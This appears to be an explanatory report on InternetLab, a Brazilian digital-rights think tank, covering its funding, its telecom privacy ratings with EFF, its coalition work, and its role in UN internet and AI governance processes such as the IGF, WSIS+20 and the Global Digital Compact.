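# InternetLab's international work on internet governance and AI

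## What is InternetLab, and where are global internet and AI rules discussed?

InternetLab is an independent think tank in São Paulo, Brazil, that studies human rights and digital technologies. It has worked as a non-profit since 2014. Its researchers look at how laws, courts, governments and technology companies affect people's rights online, and use the findings to argue for better policy. Most of this work concerns Brazil. InternetLab also does research with organisations in other countries, belongs to several international coalitions, and takes part in United Nations discussions about governing the internet and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

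### History, people and research

Dennys Antonialli, Mariana Valente and Francisco Brito Cruz, three researchers with ties to the University of São Paulo, founded InternetLab. In their letter in InternetLab's *Anuário 2016 e 2017* (2017), they wrote that the university's bureaucracy left them too little autonomy to influence policy through research. They also complained that Brazilian legal research stuck to courtroom practice and textbooks, and that few lawyers and judges knew how new technologies worked. They planned to use research as their means of advocacy, producing evidence about Brazil and taking it to legislators, judges and companies. By October 2017 they counted more than ten public hearings in Congress and invitations to events in more than 15 countries.

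Brito Cruz was still executive director in 2023. Fernanda Campagnucci now holds the post. She trained as a journalist, has a doctorate in public administration, and ran Open Knowledge Brazil, an open data and transparency group, from 2019 to 2024, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Fernanda Campagnucci* profile. The head of research is Camila Akemi Tsuzuki, a lawyer who works on platform governance, hate speech and disinformation, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Camila Akemi Tsuzuki* page. The organisation is small, with four directors and twenty other people listed for 2023.

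InternetLab also has some standing with the federal government. Costa (2025), in *Executive Director of InternetLab Joins Brazilian President's Advisory Council*, reported that the president had appointed Campagnucci to a council of business, union and civil society figures for the 2025–2027 term. She also joined an advisory board on the government's digital transformation, representing Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups.

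InternetLab divides its research into five areas:

- Privacy and surveillance, which includes police access to data, facial recognition and the personal information that welfare programmes collect.
- Freedom of expression, mainly how platforms and courts decide what stays online.
- Information and politics, such as disinformation and the use of personal data in election campaigns.
- Inequalities and identities. One project here, MonitorA, collects abusive comments aimed at candidates; its 2022 edition followed 174 women and 24 men.
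- Culture and knowledge, the newest area, which deals with copyright, streaming and open collections.

In 2020 InternetLab covered companies' use of AI under privacy and automated content moderation under free expression, with no separate area for AI.

### Funding and independence

For 2025, InternetLab names two institutional funders, which support the organisation as a whole: the Ford Foundation and Luminate, both philanthropic organisations. Its longer list of project funders includes Privacy International, a London group that campaigns against surveillance; the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that pays for research in developing countries; the Rockefeller and Wikimedia foundations; a Brazilian law firm; and WhatsApp. InternetLab lists Google, Meta and TikTok as former funders, but Meta owns WhatsApp, so a Meta company was still funding project work in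 2025.

The private sector's share of InternetLab's income fell from 19.7% in 2020 to 9.35% in 2023, when foundations supplied 63.78%. The two years are not exactly comparable because the 2023 breakdown counts investment income separately, but excluding that income raises the 2023 share only to about 10.5%. According to InternetLab's *Relatório anual 2023* (2025), Google Brasil was one of four institutional funders that year, while Meta and TikTok paid for projects. InternetLab's list of funders for 2025 does not give amounts.

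The obvious worry is that InternetLab studies the same companies that have paid it. There is a less obvious one too. Civil society groups have a seat in many internet policy discussions because they are supposed to bring a view that differs from those of governments and industry. If a company pays for that seat as well as occupying its own, it may in effect speak twice. OpenGlobalRights' *Unpacking funder influence over digital rights nonprofits* describes a June 2023 workshop on this problem with 30 people from nonprofits, funders and universities. The organisers separated three kinds of influence:

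- Autonomy is the capacity to make decisions without pressure from a funder. Participants mostly placed themselves around the middle of the scale.
- Dependence is subtler. When a funder changes its priorities, nonprofits that need the money may follow, even if the funder never asks them to and does not know it is happening.
- Accountability means answering to the funder for how the money was spent, which is reasonable in itself but can turn into control over the work.

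InternetLab adopted a funder relations policy in 2020, according to its *2020 Annual Report* (2022). The policy bans money that requires partisan activity or that people could reasonably see as favouring private interests against the public interest. Staff can check a proposed grant against these criteria before accepting it. For large grants, the check is compulsory and must involve the Audit Committee, a financial oversight body whose members come from outside the organisation.

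InternetLab also defended its contact with companies in 2017, arguing that anyone who wants to protect rights online has to deal directly with platforms because they write the terms of use and design the systems through which most people use the internet. In November 2016, for example, it mediated a meeting between Facebook and leaders of social movements about the platform's rules on speech and violence.

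The policy addresses improper conditions on a grant, which is the autonomy problem. It does less about dependence, where a funder can influence which projects an organisation thinks of proposing without setting any conditions. The check is also internal, since InternetLab's own General Assembly invites people onto the Audit Committee. IRIS, another Brazilian research centre with project money from Meta and TikTok, makes a more specific promise that no funder approves results before publication.

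Company money did not keep InternetLab away from at least two awkward subjects. In 2023, with Meta and TikTok among its funders, it expanded a public catalogue of platform rules that covered both companies, and reported finding no rules on climate disinformation. It also published a study of moderation systems that give certain accounts extra review before a platform decides whether their posts stay up. Outsiders cannot tell which subjects it might have chosen with different funders. The fall in the private sector's share of its funding probably protects it more than the policy does, though relying on two foundations for institutional support creates another dependence.

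### Brazil and the multistakeholder model

No single body makes rules for the internet, and governments disagree about who should. OpenGlobalRights describes three positions. Large companies would prefer to regulate themselves. China, Russia and some others want governments to negotiate global rules at the United Nations, which diplomats call a multilateral approach. The United States, the European Union and others have favoured multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society, academics and engineers take part alongside governments. The venues below combine the last two approaches in different proportions.

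Brazil has tried the multistakeholder model at home and then promoted it abroad. Its Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, includes ministries and the telecoms regulator alongside members from outside government. CGI.br's *Revista .br* (2024) lists twelve outside members: four from business, four from civil society, three from the scientific community and one internet expert. Civil society groups organise around the committee's elections, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Eleições CGI 2026* (2026), a guide to taking part in the latest one, lists InternetLab as a member of the coalition. Debates in CGI.br led to ten principles for the internet in Brazil. In 2014 the country adopted a law called the Marco Civil da Internet. Dias's *Netmundial* (2024) summarises the law as setting out principles, rights and responsibilities for internet use and the roles of federal, state and municipal government.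 In the same year São Paulo hosted NETmundial, an international meeting where governments and other groups agreed on principles for governing the internet. A follow-up, NETmundial+10, met there in 2024. InternetLab's founders trace their beginnings to the period of the Marco Civil and the first NETmundial. The multistakeholder model they started out with is under dispute at the UN.

The 2014 meeting produced ten principles for internet governance, among them transparency, accountability and low barriers to participation. NETmundial+10, held on 29 and 30 April 2024, was meant to make them usable. Anyone from the five groups (government, business, civil society, academia and the technical community) could contribute, and the organisers drew on 154 written submissions and more than 700 participants in person and online. The non-binding statement by NETmundial+10 (2024) contains thirteen guidelines,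 the first of which deals with differences of power between participants. It also lists the steps of a proper consultation: define the issue, find out whom it affects, share information, draft, consult again, and report what happened to the comments. The participants conceded that the 2014 principles "have not yet been fully implemented", and they proposed that the Internet Governance Forum look after the new guidelines.

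### The Internet Governance Forum and WSIS+20

The Internet Governance Forum, or IGF, is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, civil society, academics and engineers discuss internet policy. The UN Secretary-General set it up after the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Participants do not negotiate treaties, and their conclusions have no legal force, but a small organisation can propose a session and put its case to officials and companies it would otherwise struggle to meet. Working groups continue between the annual meetings, and more than 170 national, regional and youth forums have formed around the main one.

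For two decades the IGF had only a temporary mandate, until WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* recounts that the General Assembly scheduled the review in 2015. Other groups could join consultations and send comments, but governments negotiated the final text and adopted it by consensus on 17 December 2025. CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* reports that no state asked for a vote, although India found the text not ambitious enough.

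The 

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) makes the IGF a permanent UN forum, with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, but it does settle the UN's own arrangements, so the decision on the IGF has more practical effect than most of the document. The Assembly left funding undecided and invited the Secretary-General to propose a way of funding the forum sustainably.

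The hardest argument was about the role of governments. Global Partners Digital (2025), a British human rights organisation that also funds InternetLab projects, described complaints from the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shape decisions affecting everyone else. The Global South here means the countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia, which have had less say in global rules and hold less of the technology industry. Late in the talks, negotiators discussed a separate segment of the IGF for governments. This might have given poorer states more weight, but it could also have weakened the forum's multistakeholder character. They compromised on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", though the wording does not make clear how this will work in practice.

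### The Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI bodies

The Global Digital Compact is a separate agreement that UN member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. It covers digital policy broadly, including data governance and AI, and its political commitments are not legally binding. Only states could adopt it, but other groups sent in proposals. The Global South Alliance, one of the coalitions InternetLab belongs to, began with a joint submission in 2023.

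It overlaps a good deal with the World Summit process, and in the WSIS+20 text the UN General Assembly asked for coherence between the two to avoid duplication. Following parallel processes takes time and travel money, and NETmundial+10 had already pointed out that this is especially hard for people from the Global South.

On AI, the compact led to two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brings together experts to assess evidence about the technology's effects, risks and opportunities. It informs governments, but its findings are not binding. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and "all relevant stakeholders", held alongside existing UN conferences, with its first session planned for 2026. It cannot make binding rules either. The UN General Assembly also asked UN agencies to map their AI training programmes, look for gaps, particularly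 for developing countries, and report to that first session. An organisation like InternetLab can attend the Dialogue in its own name, but it cannot join the panel because seats go to individual experts.

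## How does InternetLab work with EFF, Derechos Digitales and other organisations abroad?

InternetLab's best-documented project with a foreign organisation is *Quem Defende Seus Dados?* (Who Defends Your Data?), a series of reports rating how well Brazilian internet providers protect their customers' data, especially when the police or other authorities ask for it. The series is modelled on "Who Has Your Back", reports in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, rated companies in the United States. InternetLab produced seven editions, dated 2016 to 2022. Its other work abroad includes joint research, a Latin American coalition and two larger networks, though there is little public information about some of these.

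### How the ratings worked

EFF helped InternetLab create the Brazilian version, but InternetLab wrote its own method to suit Brazilian law and carried out the ratings. In 2016 the ratings covered providers with at least 10% of the country's fixed or mobile internet access, which meant eight services: Claro, Net, TIM, GVT, and the fixed and mobile arms of Oi and Vivo. Together they carried more than 90% of Brazil's connections.

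InternetLab asked six questions about each one:

- Does it explain clearly how it handles and protects customers' data?
- Does it promise to give account information only to authorities with the legal power to ask, and connection logs only on a court order?
- Has it gone to court against abusive data requests or laws that harm privacy?
- Has it defended privacy in public debates about bills and policies?
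- Does it publish a transparency report, with the number of government requests and how often it complied?
- Does it tell customers when the government asks for their data? (This was a bonus category in 2016.)

Each category was worth up to one star, with fractions for partial compliance. In 2021, for example, the two tests in the court category were challenging a law and challenging individual requests. TIM had half a star in that category in 2020, and EFF reported that it earned a full star in 2021 by meeting both tests.

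Companies could answer a questionnaire, give a private interview and send extra material before publication. This let them correct mistakes, but it probably also favoured companies that kept good records and replied. From 2020, InternetLab also ran a check that did not rely on company submissions. Its researchers asked the providers for the researchers' own personal data and gave them a month to answer. According to EFF, Claro and Oi did not provide the data, and the others sent only basic subscriber details.

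### TIM's scores, 2016 to 2022

TIM, owned by Telecom Italia, came first or joint first in five of the seven editions. EFF published an English summary of each edition.

| Edition | TIM's result | Top of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2¾ stars | TIM |
| 2017 | 3¾ stars (mobile) | TIM mobile and Vivo |
| 2018 | 2 stars | Vivo, with 4 |
| 2019 | Below Vivo | Vivo |
| 2020 | First place | TIM |
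| 2021 | 4¾ stars | TIM |
| 2022 | Full credit in 4 of 6 categories | TIM and Oi |

The scores are not directly comparable from year to year, because InternetLab kept changing the test. In the 2018 edition it lowered the market threshold to 1%, which brought in Algar, Nextel and Sky, as EFF explained. EFF gave only whole stars that year, so it may have left out fractions and made TIM's fall look larger than it was. In 2022 InternetLab asked for more detail on cybersecurity and on sharing data with other companies, so a provider could do more than the year before and still get the same score.

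In 2016 most contracts were vague, no provider published a transparency report, and only TIM showed that it had fought abusive requests in court. EFF's *Brazil's Telecom Operators Made Strides and Had Shortcomings* (2023) covers the last edition, in which InternetLab rated six companies. Nearly all got full credit for explaining what data they collected, and five for defending privacy in court. Oi and Claro/NET released figures on government requests for the first time. Oi also disclosed that it had filed 18 lawsuits in 2021 against requests it considered unlawful.

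In seven editions, no provider earned any credit for telling users that the authorities had asked for their data. Brazilian law does not require companies to do this, but they may do so unless a law or judge requires secrecy. Without notification, people who are never charged may never find out about the request. No company published a data protection impact assessment either, which is a study of the privacy risks in how it uses data. InternetLab began looking for these assessments in 2020.

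A company could also score well despite poor practice. EFF reported that InternetLab's researchers could not get Oi, which tied for first place in 2022, to confirm whether it held their data. In 2021 TIM received a full star for its public stance on privacy and security, although InternetLab found its answers to allegations of a data breach too generic. The stars mostly measured what companies published and argued for, so they are weaker evidence of how safe customers' data was.

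### Did the ratings cause the improvement?

EFF and InternetLab hoped to start a "race to the top", in which providers would compete for customers by protecting their privacy. But in 2020, EFF wrote that the shift towards transparency was "primarily fueled" by Brazil's new data protection law, which took effect that year. In 2021, EFF credited the reports with encouraging competition between providers, but offered no evidence that customers had switched or that a company had changed a policy because of its score.

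The law may explain much of this pattern. Companies improved most at explaining how they used personal data, which the law covers, and made no progress on notification, which no law required. But some gains came before the law. EFF reported that in the 2017 edition, Vivo earned the first full stars for data information and for a transparency report, while Claro and Oi joined TIM in earning full stars for going to court. These gains could still have other causes. Vivo may have been following the group policy of its multinational parent, Telefónica. InternetLab had also urged companies to publicise their lawsuits, so some may have started to document what they were already doing.

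Algar and Brisanet provide slightly better evidence that the ratings had an effect. Algar had no star for its rules on police requests in 2020. The next year it published its first guidelines, which included the details and commitments InternetLab was looking for, and got a full star. Brisanet entered the ratings only in 2021, when the data protection law was already in force, and earned just half a star in total. The other companies were much larger, which could explain much of the gap between their scores and Brisanet's. By 2022 Brisanet had full credit for defending users in court. The law probably caused most of the improvement, while InternetLab gave companies a practical list of things to publish and a reason to do it sooner.

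### The same questions in other countries

In 2015, EFF began supporting Latin American groups to produce similar reports. By the time InternetLab launched its first edition the following year, Fundación Karisma in Colombia, Hiperderecho in Peru and R3D in Mexico had already published theirs. Derechos Digitales in Chile and TEDIC in Paraguay released reports in 2017, a week before InternetLab's second edition. The series eventually covered nine Latin American countries and Spain, according to EFF's *Brazil* page. EFF coordinated the series, but local organisations led the national reports.

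The shared questions allowed comparisons between branches of the same multinational. In 2016 América Móvil's Colombian company, Claro, had a privacy policy that was hard to find and mostly quoted the law. In Mexico, four telecoms companies had published a transparency report through their trade association, but América Móvil's Telmex had not. Such comparisons help campaigners because a company that already does something in one country has a harder time calling it impractical in another.

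Star totals are hard to compare across countries because each group adapted the criteria to its own laws, but individual practices can be compared. According to EFF's *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* page, five Colombian companies had published transparency reports by the time of Karisma's fourth edition. InternetLab found only one company in Brazil that had done so in its 2018 edition.

EFF lists 2022 as the last Brazilian edition. The Paraguayan series has lasted longer: TEDIC's *Report 2025* (2026) still presents it as current work.

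### EFF, Derechos Digitales and Al Sur today

InternetLab names EFF and Karisma among its project partners for 2025. It does not say what it is doing with either, so the EFF project could be something other than the ratings.

InternetLab now lists Derechos Digitales as a former partner. Derechos Digitales is an independent organisation, founded in 2005, that works on digital rights across Latin America. In 2022, the two groups published a report on the Auxílio Emergencial, an emergency benefit in Brazil. They described its legal rules, the agencies responsible and how claimants' data moved between them, then identified gaps in the programme's design. Derechos Digitales was also one of InternetLab's project funders that year, according to InternetLab's annual report for 2022 (InternetLab, 2024).

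Despite the "former" label, InternetLab and Derechos Digitales still belong to several of the same groups. *Memoria anual 2025* (Wahnish, 2026) lists Derechos Digitales as a member of Al Sur, the Global Network Initiative, the Global South Alliance and the Forum on Information & Democracy. InternetLab belongs to all four.

Al Sur is a coalition of Latin American digital rights organisations through which members jointly take part in discussions they might struggle to follow alone. TEDIC and four other groups, for instance, contributed through it to the consultation before NETmundial+10. InternetLab's part in Al Sur's work is often hard to see. In 2025 Al Sur signed a joint submission to the Summit of the Americas, a meeting of the region's governments, alongside EFF, Derechos Digitales, TEDIC and others. The signatories asked governments to assess the effects on human rights before using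 automated decision systems in public services. They also wanted development banks to pause investment in digital surveillance.

Al Sur, a coalition that includes InternetLab, signed the text, but this does not show that InternetLab helped to write it. Derechos Digitales and TEDIC also signed separately, but InternetLab did not. InternetLab's only visible contribution is indirect, through a footnote that cites an article two Derechos Digitales researchers published in its journal.

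Al Sur is also one of InternetLab's project funders for 2025, again without a named project. Al Sur may receive a grant and pass part of it to members doing the research. Grants passed on by other NGOs made up 8.84% of InternetLab's income in 2023, according to its *Relatório anual 2023* (2025).

### Research with other foreign partners

In several other projects, InternetLab has contributed the Brazilian part of a foreign organisation's wider work. For example, it sends monthly notes on Brazilian court decisions and bills to CELE, a free expression research centre at the University of Palermo in Argentina, and updates the Brazilian chapter of CELE's database of free expression laws. In return, InternetLab's researchers join monthly discussions of other countries' laws. Apar Gupta, who founded India's Internet Freedom Foundation, led the last one in 2022, on Indian telecommunications law.

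InternetLab and Privacy International mapped facial recognition schemes in Brazilian public schools. InternetLab also worked with Global Partners Digital and the Global Network Initiative on a project to get governments and technology companies to follow the UN's principles on business and human rights. One result was a 2022 report, written with the organisations Lapin and Article 19, on how Brazilian cities protect personal data when they buy technology.

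A project with IT for Change, an Indian organisation, was less centred on Brazil. The two organisations held a closed two-day discussion of feminist approaches to governing social media and published a summary. InternetLab helped set the agenda of an international discussion rather than supplying evidence about one country. The International Development Research Centre funded the wider project on hate speech.

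### The Network of Centers and the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network of Internet & Society Research Centers, usually called the Network of Centers, connects academic institutions that study the internet's social and legal effects. Its members have included Harvard's Berkman Center and Germany's Humboldt Institute for Internet & Society. InternetLab said when it joined that it wanted to work with other academic institutions and strengthen the role of interdisciplinary research in Brazilian policy debates. The network offers contacts, teaching and discussion across countries. InternetLab's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 list the network among its memberships but do not identify a joint project that came out of it. InternetLab's current list omits the network, so the membership may have lapsed.

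The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is a group of technology companies, NGOs, academics and investors that works on free expression and privacy. InternetLab joined in March 2024, according to GNI's *GNI Welcomes New Members* (2024). It became an academic member, while Data Privacy Brasil, which joined at the same time, was admitted as an NGO. The academic category is a slightly odd fit because InternetLab's founders had left the university system to get more freedom, but it matches the organisation's emphasis on research.

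GNI had already been a partner in the business and human rights project and had funded InternetLab project work in 2023. Jason Pielemeier, GNI's executive director, said that the two Brazilian members would help it learn from and take part in policy debates in Brazil. For InternetLab, the main benefit is probably regular access to company staff and foreign organisations working on the same problems.

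Francisco Brito Cruz, InternetLab's former executive director, has a separate entry, dated 2025, in the Global Network Initiative's (GNI) list of members. His GNI page describes him as a co-founder of InternetLab and a professor at the Fundação Getúlio Vargas law school in São Paulo. He therefore appears to have joined as an individual rather than as InternetLab's representative, though GNI does not say which of its groups he belongs to.

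It is reasonable for researchers to sit in the same body as the companies they study. They need to know how company decisions work in practice, and the provider ratings relied partly on questionnaires and interviews. Public pressure also has limits, since no Brazilian provider began notifying its users even after seven rounds of poor marks. A Brazilian organisation may also find it easier to reach a multinational's head office through GNI than through the local branch.

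However, companies can gain credibility from working with their critics even if they change very little. Researchers may become reluctant to embarrass people they meet regularly, or may learn things in confidence that they cannot publish. GNI has also paid for some of InternetLab's work, which adds a financial tie to the personal ones. InternetLab can reasonably accept these risks if it keeps publishing research that names companies and judges them by criteria that outsiders can check. *Quem Defende Seus Dados?* did this, but its last edition came out more than a year before InternetLab joined GNI.

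## What has InternetLab done at the Internet Governance Forum and the United Nations?

InternetLab has organised and spoken at sessions of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), sent evidence to a UN human rights expert, and joined coalition proposals for the Global Digital Compact. The clearest records of its own role come from the IGF in Kyoto in October 2023, where it organised one session, sent a speaker to another and introduced itself at a third. These appearances are too few to show how active it has been at the forum overall, but two of them give a fair idea of what its staff argued.

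### Advertising and disinformation

On 11 October 2023 InternetLab ran an hour-long session on how advertising helps spread and fund disinformation. IGF's *Fake or advert* (2023) names Heloisa Massaro, an InternetLab director, as moderator and her colleague Alice Lana as rapporteur. The topic grew out of Desinfo, a 2022 project in which InternetLab and a marketing agency held workshops with people who work in digital marketing in Brazil.

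Massaro described two connections between advertising and disinformation, according to the transcript in *Fake or advert* (2023) from Digital Watch, a site that tracks digital policy. First, software now places many ads across websites automatically, so a company can unintentionally fund a site that publishes falsehoods. Second, the messages in campaigns and paid influencers' posts can reinforce false or hateful ideas. Marketers should check for both risks at every stage of a campaign, according to the guide that came out of the workshops.

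An adviser to Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, asked from the floor whether the advertising industry's self-regulatory bodies could deal with the problem. Massaro thought their rules covered only part of it, since they mostly deal with ads that mislead consumers about a product and do much less about a campaign that encourages hate speech or about spending that keeps a disinformation site in business. She left open whether the state should fill the gap.

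Renata Mielli, who coordinates CGI.br, said more bluntly, "I don't believe in self-regulation in the sector." She said that Brazilian advertisers had tried to avoid rules by presenting advertising as free speech, and she pointed to the harm that medicine ads did during the pandemic. Earlier in the session she had praised InternetLab's guide for making every company in the advertising chain responsible for its part, but she wanted public rules as well as the voluntary ones that Massaro had mainly come to discuss.

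Herman Wasserman, a South African journalism professor, gave a reason to be careful with public rules when he said that African governments have used laws against "fake news" to punish critics. He added that small independent news outlets often need advertising to survive, so a rule that scared companies away from advertising with news outlets altogether could harm the journalism it was meant to protect. Anna Kompanek, from an organisation that works with local businesses, worried about governments passing laws without consulting anyone.

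Eliana Quiroz of Internet Bolivia raised the more practical difficulty of working out whom to regulate. The intermediary between Meta and its large advertising clients had been a law firm in Bolivia and a newspaper in Peru. She suggested that electoral authorities could disclose which marketing firms, influencers and data companies each party hires.

Voluntary guidance is useful to companies that already want to avoid funding disinformation, but it gives others little reason to change. Quiroz's proposal is probably the safest starting point for binding rules, because it does not require a government to decide what is false. The session's official report was vaguer, urging governments, companies and civil society to set up a framework on ethical advertising "within a specific timeframe" without saying what the timeframe was.

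### Platform regulation

A day earlier, Fernanda K. Martins, another InternetLab director, had spoken on a panel about working with policymakers. Digital Watch's *Advocacy to Action* (2023) is a machine-made summary of the panel, so it is a guide to her main points, not her exact words. Martins said that self-regulation of the internet had failed and that Brazil needed rules flexible enough to change over time. Brazil had spent three years discussing Bill 2630, a proposed online platform law, and InternetLab had worked on it with more than 50 other organisations. She complained that President Lula's government was consulting civil society less than she had expected from a country known for participatory policymaking.

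The summary records no disagreement with her, although other speakers preferred different approaches. Internet Bolivia favoured working with town councils, which can act faster than national governments and set an example for neighbouring towns. Liza Garcia, a human rights advocate, had campaigned against a law requiring SIM card registration, which one administration vetoed and the next passed.

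Nick Benequista, also on the panel, asked whether civil society could influence which laws a parliament considers. Brazil's experience was partly encouraging, because Orlando Silva, a federal deputy, had taken the platform debate into Congress, so the groups had an ally there. But Martins could not say whether the bill would pass.

### Submissions in InternetLab's own name

In June 2023 the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who reports to the UN, asked for evidence on gender and disinformation. *The gender dimensions of disinformation* (Martins, Vilela and colleagues, 2023) was InternetLab's reply. It names its four authors, which makes it the clearest example of InternetLab addressing a UN body on its own. The subject suited InternetLab, which had been collecting examples of online abuse against women candidates through MonitorA.

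Answering a call like this is one of the easier ways to contribute to the UN's work, because an organisation can do it without travelling or agreeing a text with partners. But a rapporteur can only make recommendations, and might not use the evidence an organisation sends.

There is less evidence of InternetLab's work at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Coding Rights' *What happened to the internet for trust* lists InternetLab among seven members of the Al Sur coalition at UNESCO's "Internet for Trust" conference in Paris. More than 4,000 people attended, in person or online, to discuss draft guidelines for regulating platforms, so InternetLab's attendance is weak evidence of influence.

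InternetLab does not appear among the signatories of a large civil society letter on the UN cybercrime treaty, sent to the chair of the drafting committee on 22 December 2021. The signatories feared that a vague treaty would help governments prosecute journalists, activists and security researchers. They wanted the treaty to cover a narrow set of crimes, require proof of malicious intent, and make police get independent judicial approval for surveillance. They also wanted the committee to admit organisations without formal UN status and let them take part remotely.

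The Portuguese version of the letter published by EFF (2021) lists 125 organisations as of 10 March 2022. Nine of the eleven groups that Al Sur named as members the following year had signed, all except InternetLab and Coding Rights. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, to which InternetLab now belongs, did sign, but the letter does not list the coalition's members, so the coalition's signature does not prove that InternetLab supported the letter. InternetLab's missing signature does not show opposition either, since it may have disagreed with a detail, left the matter to others or missed the deadline.

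### Al Sur's proposals for the Global Digital Compact

Most of InternetLab's visible contribution to the Compact went through coalitions. In April 2023 the coalition Al Sur sent the UN a long submission on free expression, surveillance, internet access, data protection and AI (Al Sur, 2023). Al Sur's members drafted it after a series of meetings and drew on more than 20 joint publications. As a member, InternetLab had a chance to shape the submission, but the text does not show which member wrote what.

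Its AI proposals were fairly specific:

- Governments and companies should assess the effects on human rights before they develop, buy or deploy an AI system.
- A wide range of people should take part from design through to evaluation, with offline options for those without internet access.
- Outside evaluators should check systems regularly, and providers should publish who is involved, what data they use and what risks they have found.
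- UN bodies should follow the same rules when they fund, buy or build AI.

Al Sur supported these requests with research by Derechos Digitales on public systems used for social programmes in Chile, courts in Colombia, job placement in Brazil and health care in Uruguay. Most of these systems processed personal information without adequate protection. Data protection law was often the main check on them, but Al Sur thought that most countries' laws were too immature to serve that purpose. This helps explain why it wanted assessments before deployment, since someone who needs a benefit or a job cannot easily refuse to use the system that allocates it.

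The section on internet access used a similar method. Paraguay's authorities had funded facial recognition cameras in the capital with money meant for extending internet access. Al Sur asked for public oversight of such funds.

Paloma Lara-Castro, public policy director at Derechos Digitales, later spoke for the Al Sur coalition, delivering its statement to a UN consultation on 1 March 2024 (Lara-Castro, 2024, *GDC Stakeholders Consultations*).

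### The Greater Internet Freedom consortium

In March 2024 the Greater Internet Freedom consortium, a network run by the media development organisation Internews, commented on an outline of the Compact. Its response, *Global Digital Compact*, lists thirteen members, including InternetLab and Derechos Digitales. The contact address belongs to another member, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, so InternetLab probably did not coordinate the response.

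The thirteen members thought the outline missed important priorities. It did not mention the IGF or the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), and they feared that the Compact would become a separate process with no clear connection to either. They also wanted the Compact to address the power of large technology companies and the disadvantages of Global South countries. Among other financial requests, they asked for public participation and transparency in the funding of digital public infrastructure, the shared state-backed systems for services such as digital identity and payments.

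They were less precise about AI than Al Sur was. They asked for safeguards, ways for people to seek redress, fair distribution of the benefits, and research into how generative AI affects human rights and democratic institutions. They also objected to treating AI as a technology of the future when people were already living with it.

Some of these requests can be compared with what governments adopted in September 2024:

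| The consortium's request | What happened |
|---|---|
| A separate principle on gender | The Compact has one |
| International dialogue on AI that includes civil society | The Compact led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| No duplication of existing processes | In December 2025 the UN General Assembly was still asking for coherence between the Compact and WSIS |

The gender principle comes from Derechos Digitales' *Defending Our Voice* (2025). The match does not show that the consortium led to the wording, because gender equality was a long-standing UN goal and many other organisations and governments were commenting on the same text. Even if the consortium did change a sentence, InternetLab may not have suggested the change.

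The Greater Internet Freedom Consortium also commented on NETmundial+10 and on "The Internet We Want", a vision paper from the IGF's Leadership Panel. InternetLab's role in these comments is harder to establish. The consortium submitted its NETmundial+10 comments for a network of more than 100 organisations in 39 countries and did not name InternetLab. In its comments on the vision paper, the consortium asked for binding commitments against internet shutdowns and for telecoms companies to report better on government orders, an issue InternetLab knew well from rating Brazilian providers.

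For NETmundial+10, the consortium argued that the principles agreed in 2014 were good enough and that the problem was getting people to follow them. It suggested that governments publish every comment they receive and say which recommendations they have accepted or declined.

### Being present and setting the agenda

In July 2025, Derechos Digitales organised a session in Geneva on Global South participation, as part of the WSIS process. InternetLab was not among the listed speakers. Nandini Chami of IT for Change, the Indian organisation that had worked with InternetLab on social media governance, argued that gaining access to discussions is only half of the problem. According to Digital Watch's *Defending Our Voice* (2025), she said that participation also means having a say in the agenda and seeing participants' concerns reflected in the outcome.

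Her example was digital public infrastructure. If participants in a meeting discuss only whether these systems are "open and interoperable", they avoid the harder question of whether the systems are democratic and accountable. Someone who arrives after the organisers have chosen those terms may have little effect, however long they speak.

InternetLab chose the topic and invited the speakers for its own IGF session, but the IGF cannot make binding decisions. Governments did agree a text in the Compact process, where InternetLab was one name among eleven or thirteen. At the third Kyoto session, recorded in Digital Watch's *Global South Solidarities for Global Digital Governance* (2023), Martins only introduced herself and said she hoped to meet people and talk about shared challenges. This can be worthwhile because cooperation often starts this way, but it did not influence a policy.

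The same Kyoto session illustrated the practical barriers. Immigration problems kept one panellist out of Japan. The session began at 8.30 a.m., which a Pakistani participant pointed out was around 4 a.m. in many of the countries it was about. People who join online save the airfare but still face the time difference. Bia Barbosa, a civil society member of CGI.br, spoke at the Geneva session from Brazil at 4 a.m.

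Another problem is the number of processes. Between 2023 and 2025, an organisation with InternetLab's interests could have followed the Compact, WSIS+20, NETmundial+10, UNESCO's platform guidelines and the cybercrime treaty. Barbosa accepted that parallel discussions can bring in more points of view, but said they can also reach conflicting results and are hard for civil society in the Global South to follow. Sharing the work through coalitions is a sensible response for an organisation as small as InternetLab.

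The way governments draft texts may be the most serious barrier, because even NGOs that can afford to attend may have no say over the final wording. Lara-Castro said that civil society groups sometimes get three minutes to comment on several chapters and never learn what happened to their suggestions. Derechos Digitales also criticised "silence procedures", under which negotiators treat a text as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. An NGO that spots a problem at that stage has to persuade a government to object for it.

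### Do open consultations solve the problem?

Supporters of open consultations can reply that civil society did get its proposals into the Compact process, and that better procedures already exist. The São Paulo guidelines from NETmundial+10 set out how to run a consultation, including twelve practical steps. Barbosa stressed that the guidelines also apply to negotiations between governments. Michel Oliveira de Souza, of the UN human rights office, recommended them as a source of concrete examples. He also said organisers should share the agenda early and help pay for travel.

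The guidelines have attracted some attention since 2024. EuroDIG's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2025) records a European workshop on how to use them, and IGF (2025) reports the launch of the NETmundial+10 statement in the six official UN languages. Derechos Digitales wanted governments to name the guidelines in the WSIS+20 text. It also asked for a permanent IGF, which the General Assembly granted five months later. Many others had wanted this too, so the decision doesn't show that civil society influenced the outcome.

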